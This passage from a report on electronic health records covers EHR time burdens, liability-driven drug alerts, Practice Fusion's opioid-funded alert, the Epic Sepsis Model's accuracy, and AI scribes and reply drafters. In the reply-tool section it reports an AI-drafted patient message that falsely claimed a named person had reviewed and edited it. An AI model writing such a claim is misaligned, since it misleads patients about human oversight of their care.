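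Records can also make care look more extensive than it was. KFF Health News covered a study that found no sign of hospitals using EHRs to overbill Medicare, but the article also quoted a critic, Simborg, who had seen doctors document things he knew they had not done. He blamed haste and software that fills in default text at a click, not dishonesty. Such false entries could easily go undetected in an average across many hospitals.

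The most encouraging result is that EHRs were associated with lower hospital mortality over time. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, compared the number of functions in each hospital's EHR with the share of patients aged 65 and over who died within 30 days, using data from 3,249 hospitals between 2008 and 2013. At the start, mortality was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function a hospital had (Physician's Weekly 2018). It then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions, which would eliminate the difference in about 15 months. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

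Small and non-teaching hospitals gained the most. The researchers suggested that large teaching hospitals were already working on quality and had less room to improve (UCSF, 2018). Other changes in the same years could have contributed to the gains, as at Pittsburgh and Stanford.

### Early losses or captured gains

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the productivity paradox. Erik Brynjolfsson, also an economist, and his colleagues explain much of it with a "J-curve". A firm that buys computers must also retrain its staff and reorganise their work. This takes time and money but produces nothing the firm can sell, so measured productivity falls at first. It rises above its old level once the new way of working increases output.

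Hospital costs fit this account in some places. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) found that electronic records generally raised hospitals' costs slightly between 1996 and 2009. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* summarises the results by location: costs fell after three years where technical expertise was plentiful, but were still higher after six years elsewhere. We would expect this difference from the J-curve, because the records save money only if someone can reorganise the work, so waiting does not guarantee a gain.

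The evidence that mortality later improved is stronger than the evidence that it was worse at first. The higher initial death rate comes from comparing hospitals that had more functions with hospitals that had fewer, and those with more may have treated sicker patients. When hospitals added functions during the study, estimated mortality improved without an initial rise in deaths.

So far, doctors' time has not followed a J-curve. The Wisconsin clinics had fully installed Epic by 2008, so their doctors were well past the learning stage when Arndt and colleagues measured those long days. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 141 academic primary care doctors, found that a full-time doctor's weekly EHR time rose from 1,227 minutes in 2019–20 to 1,310 in 2022–23. EHR time rose by 28.4 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments.

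National figures published in 2024 are also high. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports an average of 5.8 hours in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and 7.3 hours in primary care. Many doctors have fewer than eight scheduled hours in a day, so these are not daily totals. *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics* explains that Epic's usual measure stops counting after five seconds without activity. It can therefore give much lower totals than the 90-second limit used in Wisconsin.

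The rival explanation is that the software did save time, but payers and regulators used it up by demanding more documentation. Meaningful use did add required fields, and longer American notes also support this explanation. But the 2021 change in billing rules had little effect on notes, and some of the extra work came from patients. In the Wisconsin system, patients' use of the online portal grew by 62% between 2013 and 2016, while office visits per patient stayed level. Most primary care doctors had no time set aside for portal work.

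A broader version of the rival explanation fits the evidence on doctors' time better than the J-curve does. Once a doctor uses electronic records, an insurer can easily require another field, a manager can add a reminder and a patient can send a question. None of them has to free up time for the doctor first. Some of the extra work is worthwhile, since a patient who gets an answer without taking a morning off work has received useful care, even if a count of office visits misses it.

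Hospitals now hope to recover some of that time with AI that drafts the notes. If they fill the time saved with more appointments or messages, doctors will have no extra time to check the drafts.

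## How fear of lawsuits shaped drug warnings and vendor contracts

Companies that sell drug warnings, like insurers and managers, can add to a doctor's work without paying for her time. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to warn about almost everything, because doctors, not the company, lose the time spent reading the warnings.

### Why a company keeps a weak warning

Suppose a warning about a minor interaction appears 10,000 times a year across a company's customers and helps one patient. If doctors take five seconds to dismiss it each time, they spend about 14 hours a year on it in total, spread across so many of them that nobody notices. Each dismissal also makes them a little more likely to dismiss the next warning, which may be important. Nobody bills the company for the lost time or the added risk. But if the company deletes the warning and that one patient is harmed, the patient's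 lawyer can point to the deletion.

The same reasoning applies to thousands of drug pairs, so the database grows. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), Ridgely and Greenberg, two policy researchers at RAND, report that vendors' lawyers advised them that a legal claim could focus on an interaction missing from the database. Vendors responded with "massively over-inclusive" warnings, and some wrote contracts that stopped hospitals from changing the warnings' severity levels.

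Hospitals have their own reasons to leave alerts on. If a hospital makes even a trivial change to the software, the vendor can argue that the change contributed to an injury. A patient who sues a hospital for its own negligence must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the flaw. The minutes of a committee that voted to remove a warning could help prove this.

This strategy may not even protect the vendor. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a patient could call excessive warnings a design defect because they make the useful ones worthless. They could not tell whether vendors faced a greater risk from excessive warnings or from leaving one out. Vendors seem to have worried more about leaving one out, and in 2019 PSNet still listed developers' fear of liability as an obstacle to removing alerts.

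### How few cases reached the courts

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it through negligence, and caused harm as a result. Most patients who experience a medical error never sue, and those who sue win only about one case in five.

Ridgely and Greenberg searched for lawsuits about drug interactions. One national database of verdicts and settlements returned 22 results, perhaps six to eight of them malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They also searched federal and state verdicts for cases involving decision support, order entry or electronic records, and found two of some relevance, neither about drug interactions. In one, a computerised testing system treated a high result as an error and did not report it to the doctor, and the patient died undiagnosed.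 The other involved an electronic record that users could not amend, and the doctor won.

Appeal courts set the precedents that bind later cases, but the researchers found no appeal decision that depended on a drug interaction alert. No court had yet applied product liability, the law on defective products, to computer software.

Aaron Kesselheim, of Brigham and Women's Hospital, and his colleagues used product liability principles and research on decision support to reach a similar conclusion in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce alert fatigue* (2011). They wrote that fewer or better-tailored warnings would not carry a high risk of litigation for vendors, hospitals or doctors.

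The lack of lawsuits is hard to interpret. Vendors seldom left a warning out, so patients had few chances to sue over an omission. That does not explain why so few claims were brought against doctors, who overrode most interaction alerts. One possible reason is that patients rarely learn that an alert appeared. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* (2016) quotes Helen Haskell, a patient safety advocate, who notes that patients can request their records but do not see the doctor's screen during care. The searches for lawsuits also took place when many hospitals had only recently bought an EHR or had none. They are good evidence that vendors acted more on fear than on court rulings, but weaker evidence about what has happened since.

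A single case can still change medical practice. In the mid-1980s, Libby Zion died in New York after an alleged drug interaction. The court found her doctors negligent, but the verdict set no precedent because nobody appealed it. Yet the controversy led New York to pass legislation, including limits on trainee doctors' hours, that influenced training across the country. A vendor's lawyer could reasonably worry that the company would become the next such example, even if the odds were low.

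### How an override becomes evidence

Like a paper chart, an EHR shows what the doctor ordered, but it can also show what the software displayed to her beforehand. In the American Medical Association's *The hidden dangers of EHR pop-up fatigue*, a doctor named Bushman explains that the software records what doctors click, what they skip and how long they spend on a page. She thinks this could lead to liability cases.

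*Did you override an EMR's alert?* tells doctors to expect to be asked at trial whether the computer warned them that the drug could cause a reaction. The best answer is that the doctor saw the warning and judged the risk to be trivial, preferably with a note saying so and a record of having discussed it with the patient. This advice is sound for one alert, but documenting 50 overrides at a minute each would take a doctor most of an hour. She could more quickly pick a standard reason such as "will monitor", but that may look worse than no reason if she never ordered the monitoring test.

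A jury would also know that an injury followed the alert, whereas the doctor saw it among many alerts that no injury followed. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, had already argued that too many warnings might increase doctors' malpractice risk. Their later article calls the doctor's position a "Catch-22", because the software produces more warnings than she can heed and keeps proof of the ones she ignored.

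The nearest precedents Ridgely and Greenberg found were two Louisiana cases involving the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a printed drug guide. The courts held that doctors had failed to meet the standard of care because they did not consider the guide's warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg infer that a court would judge a doctor even more harshly for ignoring the same warning on a screen.

A doctor who overrides a drug warning is not automatically negligent. Most states compare a doctor with the average doctor nationwide, and the average doctor overrides most drug interaction alerts. A defence lawyer could therefore use the hospital's logs to show that colleagues routinely dismissed the same warning. This defence would be weaker in the few states where a court can find a practice negligent even if the whole profession follows it. Logs can also help a doctor prove that she followed a guideline.

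Doctors also face legal risk when they follow the software. Legal commentators expected courts to hold a doctor responsible if she accepted bad advice from decision support, even when the error was in the vendor's database. Their reasoning resembles the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. Ridgely and Greenberg thought software companies would probably enjoy similar protection.

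The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a related assumption in a 1989 draft policy, which exempted software from active oversight if its use involved "competent human intervention" before anyone's health was affected. By 1996 the agency was less confident, observing that software was becoming so complex that it was hard to say when practitioners understood it well enough to notice significant errors. Clinician review of AI also assumes that practitioners can notice such errors, though AI is much harder to understand than a list of drug pairs.

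### The remedies and what became of them

The main remedy was an agreed list of serious drug interactions. The federal office for health information technology had already asked RAND and Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group, to produce one. If experts endorsed the list, a vendor or hospital that used it could more easily defend leaving out the weaker warnings, because it could say it had followed a professional consensus. Ridgely and Greenberg considered five ways to give such a list legal weight or to protect vendors directly.

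| Proposal | How it would reduce legal risk | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Medical societies endorse the list | Courts could treat it as part of the standard of care | Experts found it hard to agree, and someone must pay for updates |
| FDA approves decision support as a high-risk device | Approval would block many state lawsuits against vendors | Approval is slow and expensive |
| Meaningful use rules endorse the list | Doctors could argue that federal rules required it | Regulators had said that judging individual alerts was beyond the rules' scope |
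| Government makes the list a condition of certifying software | Every certified product would use the same list | Certification covered what software can do, not its medical content |
| Congress creates a "safe harbor" | Choosing the shorter list could not count as negligence | Congress would have to override state law |

Kesselheim and colleagues had doubts about the last proposal themselves. Their searches had found no compelling evidence that a shorter list would increase anyone's legal risk, so a special law against that risk was hard to justify. They recommended stronger government regulation and international guidelines on the most important warnings. Kesselheim told HealthExec's *Q&A* that doctors who follow federal prescribing guidelines are generally protected from liability, and that vendors might like the same protection.

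Jodi Daniel, who directed policy at the federal health technology office, gave the government's cautious reply in *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support* (2012). She agreed that a list could help, but argued that experts should write it and that keeping it up to date would be difficult and expensive. She thought FDA regulation was unlikely in the short run and preferred better screen design and talks between vendors, hospitals and insurers.

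A national database is possible, since the Netherlands had one that supplied the alerts for all the country's order entry systems. In the US, drug databases continued to classify different interactions as major, and KFF Health News reported that hospital task forces often decided for themselves which risks deserved an alert. Congress also moved away from the FDA option in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act exempted much decision support from regulation as a medical device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

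A less ambitious federal rule may have helped more. From 2010, certified software had to let some users adjust interaction and allergy notifications, for example by setting the severity level that triggers them, so hospitals that wanted fewer alerts could have them. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut interruptive interaction alerts by 40%, partly by using patients' data to filter them. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports that a hospital can reduce alerts without compromising safety, although detecting a small rise in rare injuries would require a very large number of patients.

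Fear of lawsuits slowed hospitals but did not stop them. Progress has nevertheless been patchy. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, still calls alert fatigue the central challenge for decision support, and notes that single-site studies have shown the proposed solutions to be feasible.

Hospitals also add alerts because of outside pressures other than lawsuits. Hussain (2021), in *Alert fatigue as a consequence of external accountability approaches to patient safety*, interviewed 14 clinicians and administrators at a California health system and traced excess alerts to accreditors, insurers and government incentive programmes. One alert told doctors to check a state database before prescribing opioids, as California law required. An outpatient pain clinic saw the full text, including exemptions for emergency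 departments, surgery and hospices. Some doctors found the alert useful because it helped them comply. The interviews cannot show how many alerts have this origin, but a hospital that added alerts to satisfy a regulator would keep them even if nobody sued.

### Contracts that moved the risk to hospitals

Vendors also protected themselves through their contracts. In 2009 Ross Koppel, who had led the Philadelphia study of order entry, and David Kreda drew attention to "hold harmless" clauses, in which the hospital agrees to cover the vendor's liability if a patient sues over the software. According to Ridgely and Greenberg, these clauses protected the vendor even when staff had followed its instructions exactly. Most vendors also disclaimed warranties, which made it harder for a hospital to sue over a faulty product.

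These clauses give vendors less reason to fear being sued over a missing warning, because their customers have promised to pay their legal costs. Vendors still have some reason to worry, since patients never signed the contract and can sue them anyway, and the hospital may not be able to pay. Daniel pointed out that the clauses may also relieve vendors of any need to fix alert fatigue. A company would sell the same bloated database whether it feared lawsuits or had no reason to spend money on improving it. She proposed looking for ways to place liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk.

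Some contracts also had "gag clauses" that restricted what customers could say. These clauses could treat the vendor's screens as confidential, so a hospital that found a dangerous display could not freely publish a screenshot or send it to other hospitals. This secrecy matters because other hospitals may have the same fault, as was the case with Cerner's unknown queue.

The Cures Act also limited these clauses. To keep federal certification, a vendor may not stop customers from communicating about the software's usability, its security or their experiences with it. A 2020 federal rule put this into practice and specifically covered screenshots, with narrow exceptions. The limits apply only to vendors of certified software, and they do not require anyone to report a fault.

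### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

Unlike a vendor that warns too much for fear of lawsuits, Practice Fusion, an EHR company in San Francisco, had a financial interest in which drugs doctors chose. It gave doctors its software for free and earned part of its revenue from drug companies that paid for alerts, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

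Practice Fusion admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, that from about autumn 2013 it sought payment from an opioid maker for an alert about pain. It promised the opioid maker a good return on its investment, and the opioid maker's marketing department provided nearly $1 million and helped design the alert. The Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* identifies the payer as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, which paid between April and December 2016.

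The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain. One trigger was a pain score of four or higher twice within four months, according to Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*. The software could then open a menu of treatments, including physical therapy, biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, and both short-acting and extended-release opioids. Prosecutors objected that the menu departed from medical guidelines and offered extended-release opioids whether or not they suited the patient's condition.

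The alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, according to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*. At that volume, an alert that steers doctors in a harmful direction can do harm even if they dismiss it almost every time. For example, if only one alert in 2,000 had led to an extra opioid prescription, there would have been about 115,000 extra prescriptions.

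In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in the first criminal case against an EHR vendor. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. It also settled, without a court ruling, civil allegations about 13 other arrangements with drug companies and allegations that it had obtained federal certification dishonestly, causing doctors to claim meaningful use payments they were not entitled to.

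The agreement required Practice Fusion to publish documents about the scheme and to have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Independent approval addresses a weakness that clinician review cannot. A careful doctor could have rejected the opioids on the menu as wrong for her patient, but she could not have known from her screen that a marketing department had helped to write the menu.

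## The Epic Sepsis Model

Unlike Practice Fusion's pain alert, which followed fixed rules, the Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from many facts in a patient's record. The EHR vendor Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, making it one of the most widely used predictive models inside an EHR. Staff still saw an ordinary alert, but the model, like modern AI systems, had learned from past patients' data when to raise it.

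Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the US, and early antibiotics and fluids improve survival. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), intensive care doctor Tom Valley explains that the symptoms are vague, so doctors struggle to tell which patients with an infection can go home and which may need intensive care. Doctors also disagree about how to define sepsis and when it starts, which makes warning software hard to evaluate.

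### From a score to an alert

The first version used penalised logistic regression. During development, this method gave each fact in the record a weight based on how well it predicted sepsis, and a penalty kept the weights small so that the model would not fit quirks of its training data. In use, the software added up the weighted facts and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The inputs included antibiotics.

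The model triggers an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's academic hospital chose 6. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also flags more patients without it.

Epic did not charge for the model, and it paid hospitals to adopt features of this kind. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes an "honor roll" programme, launched in 2017, that paid health systems up to $1 million. Epic replied that the programme required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but when hospitals installed it, outsiders had published little about its accuracy.

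### What the Michigan researchers found in 2021

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

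At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to review about eight charts to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Most of the 843 patients had received antibiotics in time, but 183 had not. The model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

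Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases and would have missed more. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the 0.63.

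Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a better argument, since sepsis can be fatal. Whether 183 patients justify nearly 7,000 alerts depends on who has to read the alerts. A nurse assigned to sepsis might manage to review 38 charts for each useful alert, but a ward doctor who also gets dozens of drug warnings probably would not.

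### How the model picked up doctors' suspicions

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about when sepsis begins, but Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its own analysis. Epic's developers had used the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's view, they had therefore built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

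Suppose a patient develops a fever at noon. At one o'clock the doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model takes in the new orders, and its score jumps at 1:15. At three o'clock, test results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. This counts as nearly two hours' warning from the model, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it.

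In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy depended on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020. They dated this suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

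| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent in the first row because that row includes scores calculated after patients had developed sepsis. Once the researchers removed everything that followed the doctors' first orders, the model did no better than chance.

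Leakage does not account for the whole drop. The record also contains less information early in a stay, which would hurt any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that left out orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The length of the stays may also have contributed, because the researchers used each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours of admission, while patients without it typically stayed for more than three days and had far longer to reach a high score by chance. Still, Epic's model lost more accuracy than the comparison model, which is consistent with its reliance on what doctors had done.

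Leakage also makes clinician review less reliable. A doctor who is unsure may order a blood culture, see the risk score rise and take the rise as independent confirmation, when it partly reflects her own order. Pablo Garcia's nurse made a similar mistake at UCSF when she relied on a barcode scan that could only show that the medication matched the order.

### The second version

Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The new version combines many small decision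 trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far. It covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

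| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better at every site than the first, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 when it ran silently on the same patients. The leakage also seems much smaller, since accuracy barely fell when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. In the cases it caught, the second version was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

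Most alerts were still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Staff at the sites would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

The last row of the table matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient hasn't had a blood count. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count, so 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan is only about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

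The Sepsis-3 definition, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors never recognised a patient's sepsis, the study could not count it as either a correct alert or a missed case. The alerts were also live, so they could have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would have helped patients meet the definition. Sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests this effect was small.

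Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied scores that staff at three hospitals near Boston could not see, which avoided the problem of live alerts. The hospitals had not tuned the model. Across 31,951 stays, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one when the researchers used each patient's highest score. When they instead tested each hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

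The usual method favors the model in two ways. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so the model had few chances to be wrong about them. The hourly method is closer to what staff experience, although its results depend on the time window researchers choose. Wong and colleagues also looked at individual scores and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference from Boston, but the methods differed too.

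The two studies also have different implications for muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, a common remedy for alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces interruptions. In Boston, simulated muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore check which ones it loses.

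*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of only 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models. That objection is fair, and the older results are now mainly of historical interest, although more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

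### Systems with better results for patients

None of these accuracy studies shows whether patients did better. The kidney injury alerts at Yale drew attention to a real condition without improving outcomes overall, and a sepsis alert could fail in the same way. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured the alerts' effects on real care.

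One of the three evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), 20 doctors and nurses described using TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. One doctor called the hospital's previous alert, which followed a fixed rule, "irritating" because it kept prompting the doctor to reorder a lactate test, even for patients the doctor had already judged not to have sepsis.

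The TREWS developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, because clinicians had told them that they wanted to confirm a warning at the bedside. Alerts came later than they could have, but staff could check them. Clinicians could also question the developers' choices and adjust the alert's sensitivity to their own patients. None of those interviewed fully understood the model, and they did not think an explanation of its calculations would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it and researchers had tested it.

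Across five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 73% of them within three hours and 89% eventually, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The figures come from different hospitals and do not measure quite the same response, but the gap is too large to dismiss. TREWS's 38% also looks much better than the first Epic model's 12%, although sepsis is easier to identify when an alert comes only after organ dysfunction, and a clinician's agreement is not an independent diagnosis.

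*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS with lower sepsis mortality and faster antibiotics, and calls the study behind this a trial, but the study did not randomise patients. It compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer. Prompt responses may have saved lives, but doctors may also respond faster when a case is clear or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway. The comparison also cannot show how patients would have fared without TREWS.

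COMPOSER, a deep-learning model at the University of California, San Diego, sends its alerts to emergency nurses, who can examine the patient and call the doctor. Boussina and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer patients with sepsis died after the hospital introduced COMPOSER. They adjusted for earlier trends, which makes their study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. But other improvements at the same time could have contributed, as they could have to the fall in deaths after Stanford introduced order entry.

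Randomised trials deal with this problem better. In a Thai trial of a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Even Epic's first version has some randomised evidence in its favour. In a randomised project in its emergency department, MetroHealth in Cleveland showed the model's warnings to doctors and pharmacists. Epic (2021) reports that patients received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful overtreatment. Pharmacists may have been important because they could prepare the drug as well as read the alert. A mediocre model can apparently help if its warnings reach someone ready to act, though one emergency department's result does not show that it would help on the wards.

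The randomised evidence on deaths comes from the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, in which hospital wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order. The alert used a simple rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion instead of a learned model. After an alert, staff ordered more lactate tests and intravenous fluids, and fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days. The random order makes the trial stronger evidence than the TREWS or COMPOSER studies, but more wards had the alert on in the later months, which included much of the pandemic, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for time. The trial compared an alert with no alert, so it also does not show that the rule was more accurate than the American models.

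### Testing models on a hospital's own patients

A hospital cannot assume that another hospital's results will apply to it. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. The first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

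Local testing takes data, analysts and time. Some hospitals told STAT that Epic's first model benefited patients after staff refined it, but that the refining took at least a year. A hospital can also run a new model silently first, as the Boston hospitals did, and compare its scores with patients' outcomes before anyone acts on the scores. Wong's team could not do this because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

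In the 2024 national survey, fewer than half of the hospitals with predictive models had both tested most of them locally and monitored them after launch. That figure does not measure how well hospitals tested them. A hospital that included scores from after treatment began could have measured an AUC of 0.87 for Epic's first model, as Kamran and colleagues did, and concluded that the model was ready to use.

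## AI-written notes and replies to patients

Hospitals buy AI writing tools mainly to reduce the paperwork that came with electronic records. In one Wisconsin study, that paperwork took up nearly six hours of a family doctor's day. The two tools in wide use are ambient scribes, which draft visit notes, and reply tools, which draft answers to patients' messages. Both depend on a clinician to read and correct the drafts.

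### From a conversation to a signed note

An ambient scribe records the visit, often through an app on the doctor's phone. In the process that *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes, software detects the voices and separates the speakers, and an LLM turns the transcript into a structured note. The doctor then reads and edits the draft, and signs it to make it part of the patient's record.

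Dictation software types what a doctor deliberately says to it. An AI scribe has to work out from an ordinary conversation what belongs in the note, so it can leave out details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out.

In systems that draft replies, a patient sends a message through the hospital's portal, and an LLM writes an answer before the doctor opens the message. In early versions, the LLM was usually GPT-4 inside Epic's inbox. The doctor can edit the draft or discard it and write her own, and she approves the text by sending it. One sample draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited it. The software wrote that statement before anyone had reviewed the draft, so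 a patient could have received it even if the doctor sent the draft unread.

### Minutes saved in the trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to write notes with one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or in their usual way, for two months from November 2024. Average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but also fell by 18 seconds in the group without a scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Nabla's net saving was therefore about 23 seconds a note. DAX saved no significant time.

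*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per encounter for DAX. Low use explains part of the gap. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about 30% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it. If all the time Nabla saved came from the visits in which doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds in each, still far less than the five minutes advertised for DAX.

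The clinicians in the University of Wisconsin's trial were more enthusiastic. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians who were willing to use a scribe made by Abridge received it in three waves, in random order, over 24 weeks. Those still waiting were the comparison group. Clinicians with the scribe spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (95% confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes). Median use was 71%, which may explain why the saving was larger than at UCLA.

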